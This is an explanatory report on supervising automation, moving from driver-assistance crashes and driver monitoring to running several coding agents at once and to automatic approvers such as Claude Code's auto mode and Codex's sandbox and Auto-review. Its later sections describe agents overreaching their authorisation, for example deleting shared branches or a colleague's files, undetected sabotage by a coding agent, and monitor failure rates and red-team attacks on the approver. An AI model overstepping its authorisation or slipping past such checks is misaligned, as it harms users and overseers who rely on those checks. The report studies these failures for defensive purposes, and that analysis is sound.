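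NHTSA has two open investigations into Full Self-Driving. One, which it escalated in March 2026, covers 3.2 million cars and is about whether the system can fail to detect problems or warn drivers when visibility is poor. The other covers 2.9 million cars and began in October 2025, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. Both matter for supervision because drivers may get no warning in poor visibility and have to overrule the system when it makes a wrong move with no sign of uncertainty.

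The agency also investigates individual crashes, and has opened nearly 50 such investigations involving Teslas since 2016. In June 2026 it began investigating one in Katy, Texas, where a Model 3 hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver was reportedly using a driver-assistance system, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). It can take time to establish whether the car or the driver was in control. In one case, the driver had overridden the automation, according to Campbell's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026).

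In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, wrote to the US transportation secretary, citing an NBC News report that had found 43 videos of people apparently asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. He asked whether NHTSA knew about the videos and had evaluated Tesla's safeguards, including the cabin camera.

The videos suggest that some drivers can stay inattentive for longer than the monitoring should allow. They are poor evidence of how common this is, because people choose what to film and post, and a video may not show whether the automation was on or whether the driver was really asleep.

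### Ways to keep drivers engaged

Better driver monitoring is one remedy. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. Euro NCAP's top rating requires an alert after the driver looks away for three seconds, two seconds sooner than in the 2022 Fords. At 71 mph, a car travels 63 metres in those two seconds.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that earlier alerts and faster escalation could leave drivers less opportunity to do other things, although nobody has yet shown that this works over months of driving. Earlier alerts would also produce more false alarms unless the sensors improved. They also propose that cars respond more strongly the more often a driver has needed reminding during a trip.

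Another approach is to give the driver more to do. In a car with shared steering, the driver can move the car slightly within its lane without switching off the automation. Ford's and Nissan's systems allow this, while General Motors' and Tesla's stop steering when the driver turns the wheel. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey of 1,260 owners of these makes who regularly use the automation.

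The owners watched videos of motorway driving and said what they would do. In one video, the car passed a pickup truck whose trailer was touching the lane line. Owners of cars with shared steering were 40% less likely than the other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel while passing. In another, the truck and trailer weaved in and out of their lane before the car passed, and owners of cars with shared steering were 48% less likely to say so. On a clear road, both groups gave similar answers about their hands.

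Most owners believed their car allowed shared steering even when it did not, so the difference probably does not come from knowing how the system works. Alexandra Mueller, the study's lead author, suggests that drivers may avoid steering if they have to switch the system back on each time. But Ford and Nissan buyers may differ from Tesla buyers in other ways, and what people say they would do is weaker evidence than how they drive. BlueCruise allowed shared steering in both fatal crashes, but neither driver used it.

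Smoother steering can make drivers supervise less well. The NTSB cites another study in which shared steering made drivers more engaged, partly because the car kept less precisely to the centre of the lane, so drivers felt the imperfection and relied on the system less. This benefit applies only to systems that require hands on the wheel. The same report describes research in which drivers did more unrelated activities with a later system, which steered for longer without a break, than with an earlier one from the same carmaker.

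Other remedies depend less on the driver's attention. A lower maximum speed gives both the driver and the sensors more time, as the Philadelphia figures show. Better emergency braking can prevent some crashes even if the driver never looks up. From September 2029, a US rule will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the brakes must come on, but the rule does not specify how much the car must slow. Had the rule applied in the San Antonio crash, it would have required the car to brake, but not necessarily enough to save the Honda's driver.

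### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

US senators want proof of Tesla's claim that Full Self-Driving is 10 times safer than human drivers, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026). A fair test would compare similar drivers on the same kinds of road, in cars of similar age with the same emergency safety features. Motorways, for example, have fewer fatal crashes than other roads even without automation. Because a person is supervising, the crash rate reflects the safety of the car and driver together, not how safe the car would be if the driver stopped watching.

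IIHS (2024) found little evidence that older partial automation systems prevent crashes. Its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, analysed insurance claims for Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019. Claims for damage to other people's vehicles were 8% lower for cars with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, but adding Nissan's ProPILOT Assist partial automation did not reduce them further. BMW's system brought no statistically significant extra benefit either.

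In police records, Rogues with collision warnings and emergency braking had 49% fewer crashes into the vehicle in front than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, and those that also had ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer. Jessica Cicchino, the IIHS researcher who analysed the records, concluded that something other than the automation probably explained the extra reduction. It was just as large on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system. It was also largest in the dark, and cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better headlights.

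These results do not test Tesla's claim, because they come from other makes and from cars that were five to 11 years old in 2024. Neither data source showed whether the automation was on when a crash happened. The results also do not show that partial automation makes driving more dangerous. Adaptive cruise control keeps a longer distance from the car ahead, which could prevent some crashes, while distracted drivers could cause others. The two effects might cancel out, or both might be small.

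Official crash reports may not settle the question soon. US carmakers must report serious crashes involving partial automation, but only if they find out about them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash after two weeks, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, from the NTSB. A carmaker that detects crashes better could appear to have a worse safety record because it reports more of them.

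### Lessons for people supervising coding agents

Both drivers and developers tend to check less as they get used to automation. The Volvo drivers in groups A and B became more distracted after two weeks, and experienced Claude Code users are more likely to turn off permission prompts. Checking less can be sensible for developers when an agent works well. But many drivers look away even though they are risking their own lives, so making developers answer for an agent's mistakes is unlikely to be enough to keep them attentive.

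People also adapt to whatever a monitoring system measures. A driver can nudge the wheel without looking at the road, and a developer can click "Yes" without reading the command. If an employer counted approvals or timed how long developers kept a diff open, some would probably learn to do the minimum. Measuring how many known errors a reviewer finds would be more informative.

Shared steering may have an equivalent in coding. If developers can correct a file or change the plan without stopping and restarting the agent, they may step in more readily. The evidence from driving is too indirect to show that this would work, but it is a reason to test the idea.

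Driving and coding differ most in how much time a person has to respond. A car that slows to 6 mph on a motorway is a hazard, so carmakers have the car slow down only as a last resort. A coding agent can usually pause at the first sign of trouble, and developers can wait until the end to review work that is easy to undo.

Commands that erase data are an exception because they can leave a developer less time to react than the driver in Philadelphia, who had at most five seconds. If there is no backup, tracking the developer's gaze or sending an alert during the command would not help, so the check has to come before the command runs.

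## Supervising several agents at once

A driver can supervise only one car at a time, but a developer can start a second coding agent while the first is working, because agents can usually wait. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at their own organisation who regularly run several agents at once. Most worked with two to four, most commonly three. They typically started another agent to fill the time they spent waiting for the first, but the waiting soon disappeared. One of them, who ran five or six at a time, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

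### Fan-out

Robotics researchers worked out a limit on this kind of work in the early 2000s, for people guiding several robots. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define two quantities. Neglect time is how long, on average, a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working at its best again. The number of agents that one person can keep usefully at work is the fan-out:

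fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The ratio is the number of other agents the person can attend to while the first works alone, and the 1 is the first agent. If each coding agent works for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of the developer's time, the developer can attend to four others in those 20 minutes, so the developer can supervise at most five agents.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive the same limit from the share of a person's time that one robot takes up. Here each agent needs five minutes in every 25, or a fifth of the developer's time, so five agents need all of it.

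Under this formula, running agents in parallel makes little sense for small requests. If an agent works for 45 seconds, the median turn length in Claude Code, and the developer takes as long to read the result and reply, the developer can supervise at most two agents.

A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can be left alone for longer if it moves more slowly. A more capable robot may also need such elaborate instructions that the person loses more time than they gain. The same applies to a coding agent that can work for hours but needs a specification that takes an afternoon to write.

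Neglect time also depends on the supervisor, because people who distrust a robot step in sooner. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, separate how long a robot can manage alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can. In their study, the two most widely used older models overestimated fan-out. The less accurately people judged the robot's ability, the further the number of robots they actually managed fell below the limit. A developer who checks every 10 minutes on agents that could run for 20 can manage three of them instead of five.

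If the agents differ, each one's neglect time must be long enough for the person to attend to all the others. Suppose a developer runs one agent that works for six minutes at a time and then needs two minutes of attention, and another that works for 40 minutes and then needs a 10-minute review. They would take up only 45% of the developer's time, but the first agent would run out of work during every review of the second.

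### Time lost between visits

The basic formula assumes that the person turns to each agent the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time an agent spends waiting because the person is busy elsewhere or has not noticed the problem:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the five-minute visits in the example come with five more minutes of lost time, the limit drops from five agents to three.

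Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays in an experiment with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each person supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones flew themselves, and the person changed the drones' plans when something unexpected happened. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with 13.

The longest delays, averaging 264 seconds, occurred when the operator didn't notice that a drone needed help. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds while the operator dealt with another drone, and a further 82 seconds while the operator decided what to do and gave the instruction. Including the waiting time cut the number of drones one operator was predicted to handle by 36% to 67%, depending on the operator's support software.

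One version of that software highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. People became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they missed drones in trouble. Only three people used each version, so the comparison is tentative, but it suggests that a planning aid meant to save supervisors' attention can instead distract them.

### Why random requests make it worse

Even a supervisor who notices every request immediately will keep some agents waiting, because requests come at irregular intervals. Two agents may stop at the same moment, and then none may need anything for 10 minutes.

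Queueing theory has a standard model for this, which also describes a mechanic looking after several machines. Suppose that an agent's working time and the length of a visit both vary randomly, following exponential distributions with the same averages as before, 20 minutes and five minutes. With *N* agents, the share of time that the person is free is

1 / Σ [*N*! / (*N* − *k*)!] *r*^*k*

where *r* is interaction time divided by neglect time (0.25 here), and the sum runs over *k*, the number of agents waiting or getting help, from 0 to *N*. For five agents the sum is about 5.02, so the person is free 20% of the time and busy 80%. If *b* is the share of time that the person is busy, the average wait in minutes before a visit begins is 5*N*/*b* − 25.

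| Agents | Person busy | Average wait (minutes) | Visits completed per hour | Agents working, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 55% | 2.3 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 69% | 4.0 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 80% | 6.2 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 88% | 9.0 | 10.6 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 97% | 16.3 | 11.6 | 3.9 |

Going from five agents to eight produces only 21% more work, while the average wait rises from six minutes to 16. With eight agents, about three are waiting at any moment. Because each visit takes five minutes, the supervisor can make at most 12 an hour, regardless of the number of agents.

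Longer visits do more harm than extra agents. If each visit takes 10 minutes instead of five, a developer with five agents is busy 96% of the time, each request waits about 22 minutes, and total output falls by 40%.

A developer may not mind leaving cheap software idle, but their own workload is a greater concern. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, a developer reaches that point with about four agents, one fewer than the basic formula allows.

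### What the supervisor's time goes on

Agents often stop without their supervisor noticing. Ten of the 14 people Long and colleagues interviewed arranged their screens to see every agent at a glance, and some watched for a progress symbol to stop moving. They still missed questions and errors, and sometimes found that an agent had been waiting for an answer.

Once supervisors notice that an agent needs attention, they have to remember what it was doing. By the time one interviewee returned to their first agent, they could neither remember nor find what they had told it. Crandall and colleagues call the time this takes the switching interval, and a robot's performance may keep falling until the interval ends. Its length is hard to measure. Cummings and Mitchell could tell from mouse clicks when someone had selected a drone, but not when that person had understood the situation again.

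Research suggests that programmers can take a long time to resume editing after an interruption. In 2011 Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber analysed 10,000 recorded sessions from 86 programmers. The programmers started editing within a minute in only about a tenth of the sessions, and usually looked around the code first to recover their place. The sessions were ordinary work, not an experiment, so some of the delay may have had causes other than the interruption.

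Part of a person's attention can also stay with the task they have just left. In two experiments published in 2009, Sophie Leroy found that people had difficulty turning their attention away from an unfinished task and did worse on the next one. People who finished the first task switched better if they had done it under time pressure; finishing was not enough by itself. Someone supervising several agents leaves unfinished work at almost every switch. But Leroy's participants did the tasks themselves, and the effect may be stronger or weaker for people who are supervising.

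Reviewing an agent's work takes time even without switching between agents. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced text six to nine times as fast as an average adult reads. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people must also keep track of the tools an agent chose and the changes it made to its plan. Running more agents creates more to review, which tempts people to read less of it. In another study that Long and colleagues cite, 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent, most often because they had hardly reviewed the code.

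Finally, the agents' work can clash. The fan-out formula assumes independence, which for Crandall and colleagues means that no robot can do another's job or affect how well another performs. Coding agents in the same project often break this assumption by editing the same file or relying on each other's unfinished work. Going from three agents to six raises the number of pairs that can clash from three to 15. Of the 14 interviewees, 11 divided up the code or the tasks so that agents would not touch each other's work. One interviewee had found that sorting out overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

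### ParallelPilot, a tool for supervising parallel agents

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to reduce these costs. It has three parts:

- A planning screen reads the tasks and the code. It identifies tasks that would change the same file or depend on one another, and proposes which agent should do what and in which order.
- A logger records each agent's conversation and condenses it at two levels, a one-line status and a longer account of changes and decisions.
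- A dashboard shows one card per task. The card turns yellow and blinks if the agent needs an answer, and turns green when the agent reports that it has finished.

The researchers tested ParallelPilot in August 2026 with 16 developers from their company. All had run parallel agents before, though 15 described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced. Each developer worked on two small apps, one for dating and one for shopping, and used ParallelPilot for only one of them. The researchers varied which app came first and whether developers started with or without ParallelPilot. In both conditions, developers used GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, and could open as many sessions as they liked.

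Each app had six tasks and a 20-minute limit. Two of the tasks changed the same file, two were linked because one depended on the other, and two were independent. One task for each app also required a product or policy decision.

The table shows the average results. Ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
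| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "Tracking every agent took mental effort" | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Having a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Successfully redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Trusting the output | 4.50 | 4.69 |
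| Confidence in delegating without watching | 4.06 | 4.63 |

Developers completed tasks 63% faster with ParallelPilot. Fourteen of the 16 finished all six tasks with it, compared with eight without it. They also found switching between agents less disruptive, and 14 preferred ParallelPilot to their usual setup.

The last four differences in the table are not statistically significant, nor is the change in how confident developers felt when steering an agent. A modest improvement could easily go undetected in a study of 16 people. Developers also felt no less in control while running about one more agent, which is a partial success. But the improvement in noticing was large, while their ability to fix problems showed no similar improvement. When Long and colleagues asked which setup made the output easier to verify, nine developers saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose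 working without it.

The interviews suggest why. A card can show that an agent has stopped, but a developer has to look at the code to learn whether an agent that appears busy is taking the right approach. ParallelPilot may even have discouraged checking the code. One developer described "a tendency to just keep going forward" instead of inspecting the work. Two others said that working out each agent's progress in their normal setup, a task ParallelPilot took over, had helped them remember what the agent was doing.

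Developers would probably see a smaller speed gain at work, because Long and colleagues did not ask participants to review code or merge changes. At the measured rates, a task took about 3.7 minutes without ParallelPilot and 2.2 minutes with it. If each task also needed a five-minute review that the tool did not shorten, the speed gain would fall from 63% to about 20%. The researchers confirmed that the code contained the changes each task called for, but did not measure how well participants had verified or understood it.

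Other features of the study would have made the difference look smaller. Developers who finished all six tasks early had nothing left to do, and six of the eight who used ParallelPilot first said they later applied what they had learned from it when working without it. It is also unclear which part of the tool helped, and some of the benefit may have come from the five-minute video about supervising parallel agents that participants watched before using it.

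### What practitioners report

Developers who run several agents every day agree that review limits how much they can run at once, although these accounts come from a few prominent enthusiasts and include no measurements. Gergely's *New trend* quotes Simon Willison, who was sceptical of parallel agents before he started using them. Willison can review and merge only one significant change at a time, but has found smaller jobs, such as research and maintenance, that can run alongside it. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, runs parallel agents less than before because one mind can review only so much. By contrast, Sid Bidasaria, an Anthropic engineer who works on Claude Code, kept several agents running during an interview and said that it made him more productive.

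In *Your parallel Agent limit*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) puts his own ceiling at three or four agents, depending on how complex the work is. He finds that much of the fatigue of supervising them comes from worrying about agents he has not checked, and that exceeding his limit feels productive. According to Osmani, Willison has remarked that running four agents at once leaves him worn out by 11 in the morning. Both accounts fit the survey in which many developers reported a lighter workload but very demanding supervision.

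Osmani's *The Orchestration Tax is You* (2026) compares the developer to the one part of a computer program that cannot run in parallel. Under Amdahl's law, if a share *s* of a job has to happen one step at a time, the whole job can run at most 1/*s* times as fast. If the job needs five minutes of human attention in every 25 minutes, *s* is a fifth and the limit is five times as fast, the same answer that fan-out gives.

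### Remedies and their limits

Osmani's main advice is to start only as many agents as one can properly review. He also avoids handing difficult design work and strange bugs to agents running in parallel, because those tasks consist mainly of judgement. This approach requires no additional resources, but it gives up whatever the extra agents might have produced.

Some tools put the most urgent requests first. If a two-minute question and a 20-minute review arrive together, answering the question first delays the review by two minutes, while starting with the review delays the question by 20. But if an agent keeps working while it waits and could do damage, the developer should handle its request first, even if it takes longer. Reordering requests doesn't reduce the total work, so a developer who is busy 97% of the time will stay that busy. An agent that is confidently doing the wrong thing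 also won't appear in the queue, because it hasn't asked for anything.

Summaries shorten each visit. Cutting the average from five minutes to three would raise the limit in the example from five agents to seven. But a developer who reads a summary instead of the code will miss any error the summary leaves out. Long and colleagues recommend letting people move quickly from each summary to the code and the decisions behind it. They also recommend showing more detail for a change to a database's structure than for a spelling fix.

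Osmani also recommends reviewing several agents' work in one sitting. This mainly helps developers who have work of their own. Suppose four agents finish at different times during an hour, and the developer loses 12 minutes of concentration to each interruption. Reviewing all four at the end of the hour reduces the loss from 48 minutes to 12, but each agent waits half an hour on average. The developer still has to rebuild the context for each agent, so batching helps less for someone who only supervises.

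A more ambitious remedy is to put another agent in charge of the rest. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) describes a system in which a coordinating agent turns a request into a set of goals for the user to correct, then divides the work among specialised agents. The user sees progress towards each goal, and the individual steps only on request. In Zhou's example of a trip to San Francisco, the system detects that the outbound flight clashes with an evening show. It pauses the affected part of the plan, lets the rest continue, and offers the user several fixes.

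To find such problems, OrchVis gives each goal conditions that a program can test. Some are hard requirements and others are preferences. It reports whether the goal has been met, along with a score:

score = share of hard requirements met + *λ* × share of preferences met

where *λ* is the weight given to preferences. The separate yes-or-no verdict is important, because the score alone could mislead. If *λ* is 0.5, a trip that meets three of four hard requirements and every preference scores 1.25, while one that meets all the hard requirements and none of the preferences scores only 1.

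Zhou has not yet tested OrchVis with users. Even if it works as intended, the person has to trust the coordinator to interpret the goals correctly, write the right conditions and report problems. If the coordinator misreads a request, it can send every agent in the wrong direction, whereas the same mistake by a single agent spoils only one piece of work. Checking the goals carefully before work starts therefore matters most under this arrangement.

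### How robotaxi companies share out supervision

Robotaxi companies manage far more vehicles per person than any developer manages agents. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the clearest figures. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant.

That ratio is an upper limit, since many of the cars are parked or charging at any moment. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. Assuming an average speed of 20 mph, about 1,200 are moving at once, or 17 for each assistant. Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three cars but have since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026).

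Waymo's remote assistants do not watch its cars continuously, though Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as overseeing the fleet. A car requests advice from an assistant when it is unsure what to do, for instance at an unusual road closure, and it can reject that advice. Waymo has never used its assistants to move cars remotely on US roads, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph. While they do so, the neglect time is close to zero, so each person can handle only one car.

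The cars can also wait safely for a reply. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey that a truck whose request goes unanswered makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. A delay may then block traffic or annoy passengers, but it should not cause a crash.

Sharing requests among many people reduces the waiting further. Suppose requests arrive at random from a large number of cars and each takes a minute to answer. If one assistant handles their own group of cars and is busy 80% of the time, each request waits four minutes on average. If 10 assistants share 10 times as many cars and are just as busy, the average wait is about 12 seconds, because somebody is usually free.

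The ratio does not measure how independent the cars are. If each request took a minute, Waymo's 70 assistants could answer three or four requests per hour from every moving car. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their staff step in, and all refused to disclose it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

Quick answers can also be wrong. The same report describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. The companies had assured Markey that their cars would not follow dangerous advice. Because assistants respond only to requests, they also have no chance to correct a mistake when the car's software doesn't register uncertainty and request help.

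Software teams can copy part of this arrangement. Agents can work where stopping is safe, and teammates can share the work of answering simple questions, such as which of two test accounts to use. Reviews are harder to share. A remote assistant can often judge a blocked lane from the car's cameras, but whichever colleague is free may know nothing about the web shop's old orders and their row of totals.

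## Software that approves or blocks an agent's actions

Robotaxi companies need few remote assistants partly because their cars handle most situations without requesting help. Coding agents can also run with far fewer permission prompts if software takes over most of the approvals. Developers can use a sandbox, which restricts what any action can reach, an automatic approver, which is a second AI model that judges each action before it runs, or both.

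### What a sandbox can and cannot prevent

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs by default in a sandbox that limits what it can do. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the computer's operating system enforces these limits, which typically confine the agent to the current project and turn off network access. Codex can edit files and run routine commands within the limits without asking, but needs approval to go beyond them.

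Bolin, an OpenAI engineer, describes Codex's sandboxes for macOS, Linux and Windows in *Inside the Codex sandbox* (2026). Before Codex had a Windows sandbox, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or let them all run without approval, according to Wiesen in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*.

Like other limits set in advance, sandboxes work even if nobody is watching, but they allow bad changes as well as good ones within those limits. Anthropic describes them as safe but demanding to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. OpenAI's staff use a managed list that allows expected websites, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. People tired of prompts may also loosen the sandbox's limits too much. *Auto-review of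 agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had exempted every command beginning with `python`, which can run almost any program.

Permission rules have similar limits. They can match a command, a file path or a web address, but *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) points out that they cannot inspect content, so no such rule can express "never commit secrets". To apply that instruction, a person or a model must judge what a file contains.

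### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March 2026, and it is now the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. With some exceptions, an action goes through these steps:

1. **The user's own rules.** A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule triggers a prompt, and an allow rule lets it run. Auto mode ignores allow rules that would permit almost any program.
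2. **Reads and project edits.** The agent can read files and edit most of those inside the project without review. Anthropic's reasoning is that developers can inspect and reverse these edits later.
3. **A fast classifier.** A model checks everything else, including most commands, web requests and edits outside the project. It answers only yes or no, and its instructions favour blocking in doubtful cases.
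4. **A slower classifier.** If the fast check flags an action, the model considers the same information again and reasons before deciding. Most actions never incur this extra time and cost.
5. **A refusal.** The agent receives a reason and instructions to find a safer way without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

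In the web shop, the edit to the export code would go through at step 2 without anyone reviewing it. The command that rebuilds the test database would normally reach the classifier.

### Why the classifier does not read the agent's explanations

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and the agent's actions other than simple reads. Claude Code removes the agent's own messages because they might contain persuasive arguments for something the user never approved. It also removes the results of earlier actions because a file or web page could contain an attacker's instructions.

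When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the results in the classifier's input, the classifier became worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Showing it only the actions produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Auto mode does not approve an action just because it relates to the user's goal. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work on the same code. The agent set out to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Auto mode should block this. Users can also forbid an action in conversation, for example by writing "don't push". A deny rule is more dependable, because the classifier rereads the conversation each time and can lose the instruction when Claude Code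 condenses a long session.

The disadvantage is that the classifier can lack evidence it needs. If a settings file pointed the shop's test command at the live customer records, the classifier would receive the command but not the file's contents. Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps. For example, Claude Code now checks for unsaved changes before a command that could discard them, and passes the result to the classifier.

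### Published error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic reported testing the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions. The full process wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real overreaching actions, which employees had refused or someone had later flagged, and it missed 17%.

The fast check alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overreaching ones. Adding the slower check removed about 95% of the needless blocks but more than doubled the misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

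A miss rate of 17% corresponds to nine of the 52 actions, too few for a precise estimate. If *m* is the share missed and *n* is the number of actions, a standard 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, runs between

[*m* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96. With *m* = 9/52 and *n* = 52, the range is roughly 9% to 30%. This allows only for chance. The sample also leaves out overreaching actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch. And the test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier, while the default is now Claude Sonnet 5.

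### Comparing auto mode with human approval

If an agent took 10,000 actions and 20 were overreaching, auto mode at its March error rates would block about 40 of the 9,980 harmless actions and let through three or four of the overreaching ones. About 70% of its blocks would be false alarms, though the agent can usually find another way after one retry.

| Supervision | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions let through |
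|---|---|---|
| No prompts or checks | 0 | 20 |
| Auto mode | About 40 | 3 or 4 (plausibly 2 to 6) |
| Inattentive approval | Unknown | About 17 |
| Careful approval | Unknown | Unknown |

In August, Anthropic published an experiment on inattentive approval. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and swapped the text of one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

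The testers stopped only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so keeping their approval as a second check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, they were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own at risk, so developers protecting real data might do better. The commands were also obviously dangerous, whereas overreaching actions can look like sensible steps towards the user's goal.

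Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, but it doesn't report what share of overreaching actions such a person catches. That person would have to catch more than 83% to beat the March result. If every action needed approval and took 20 seconds to read, checking all 10,000 would take about 56 hours.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model detected serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, so the mode itself may not explain the difference. Because all the sessions had been flagged, these rates do not measure how often harm occurs overall.

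Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, invented deliberate attacks to test auto mode, and Anthropic strengthened auto mode in response. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

The number of actions auto mode blocks is a poor measure of how much harm it prevents. Anthropic cites one customer, the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a refusal, as evidence that the classifier is useful. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the same share of sessions would include a refusal even if every action were harmless, assuming sessions averaged about 26 actions.

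### Approvers struggle when the request is vague

Independent tests have found much higher error rates on deliberately ambiguous requests. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up old files. The requests stated a clear goal but left out details such as exactly which files to delete. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded what the request authorized.

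Part of the problem was that auto mode allows edits inside the project without review, and these made up 37% of the 253 actions that changed something. But even among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70% of those that went too far and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap from Anthropic's 17% to the different kind of work.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same 128 tasks to find out why approvers fail. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the approver allowed it. When the researchers added that the agent could delete only the user's own files, the approver blocked the same action.

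The researchers then added a sentence like this to every request and had each approver judge the same recorded actions again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions allowed, original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

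Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that were not in the request or in anything the agent had read. Calling these approvals errors is a little harsh, since even a careful colleague might not have known the rules. A stronger approver model did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's figures come from only 24 out-of-scope actions, and its approver allowed 10, 13 and 16 of them on different runs.

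Stating the limits also changed what the agents did. In 384 new runs, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Developers may not get results this good in practice, because the researchers took the stated limits from the answer key, so they were complete and correct.

In a separate comparison across nine models, the study found that approvers that had been told the limits still missed 9% of out-of-scope actions when they could not see the results of earlier actions, but only 2% when they could. The improvement was largest for commands that cancel a job by its number, because an approver cannot tell from the number alone whose job it is. Anthropic withholds these results out of concern that an attacker could exploit them, a risk the researchers did not test.

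### How OpenAI combines a sandbox with an approver

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Trębacz and colleagues describe it as a separate agent that decides, in the user's place, whether Codex may act outside its sandbox. Codex acts freely inside the sandbox. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

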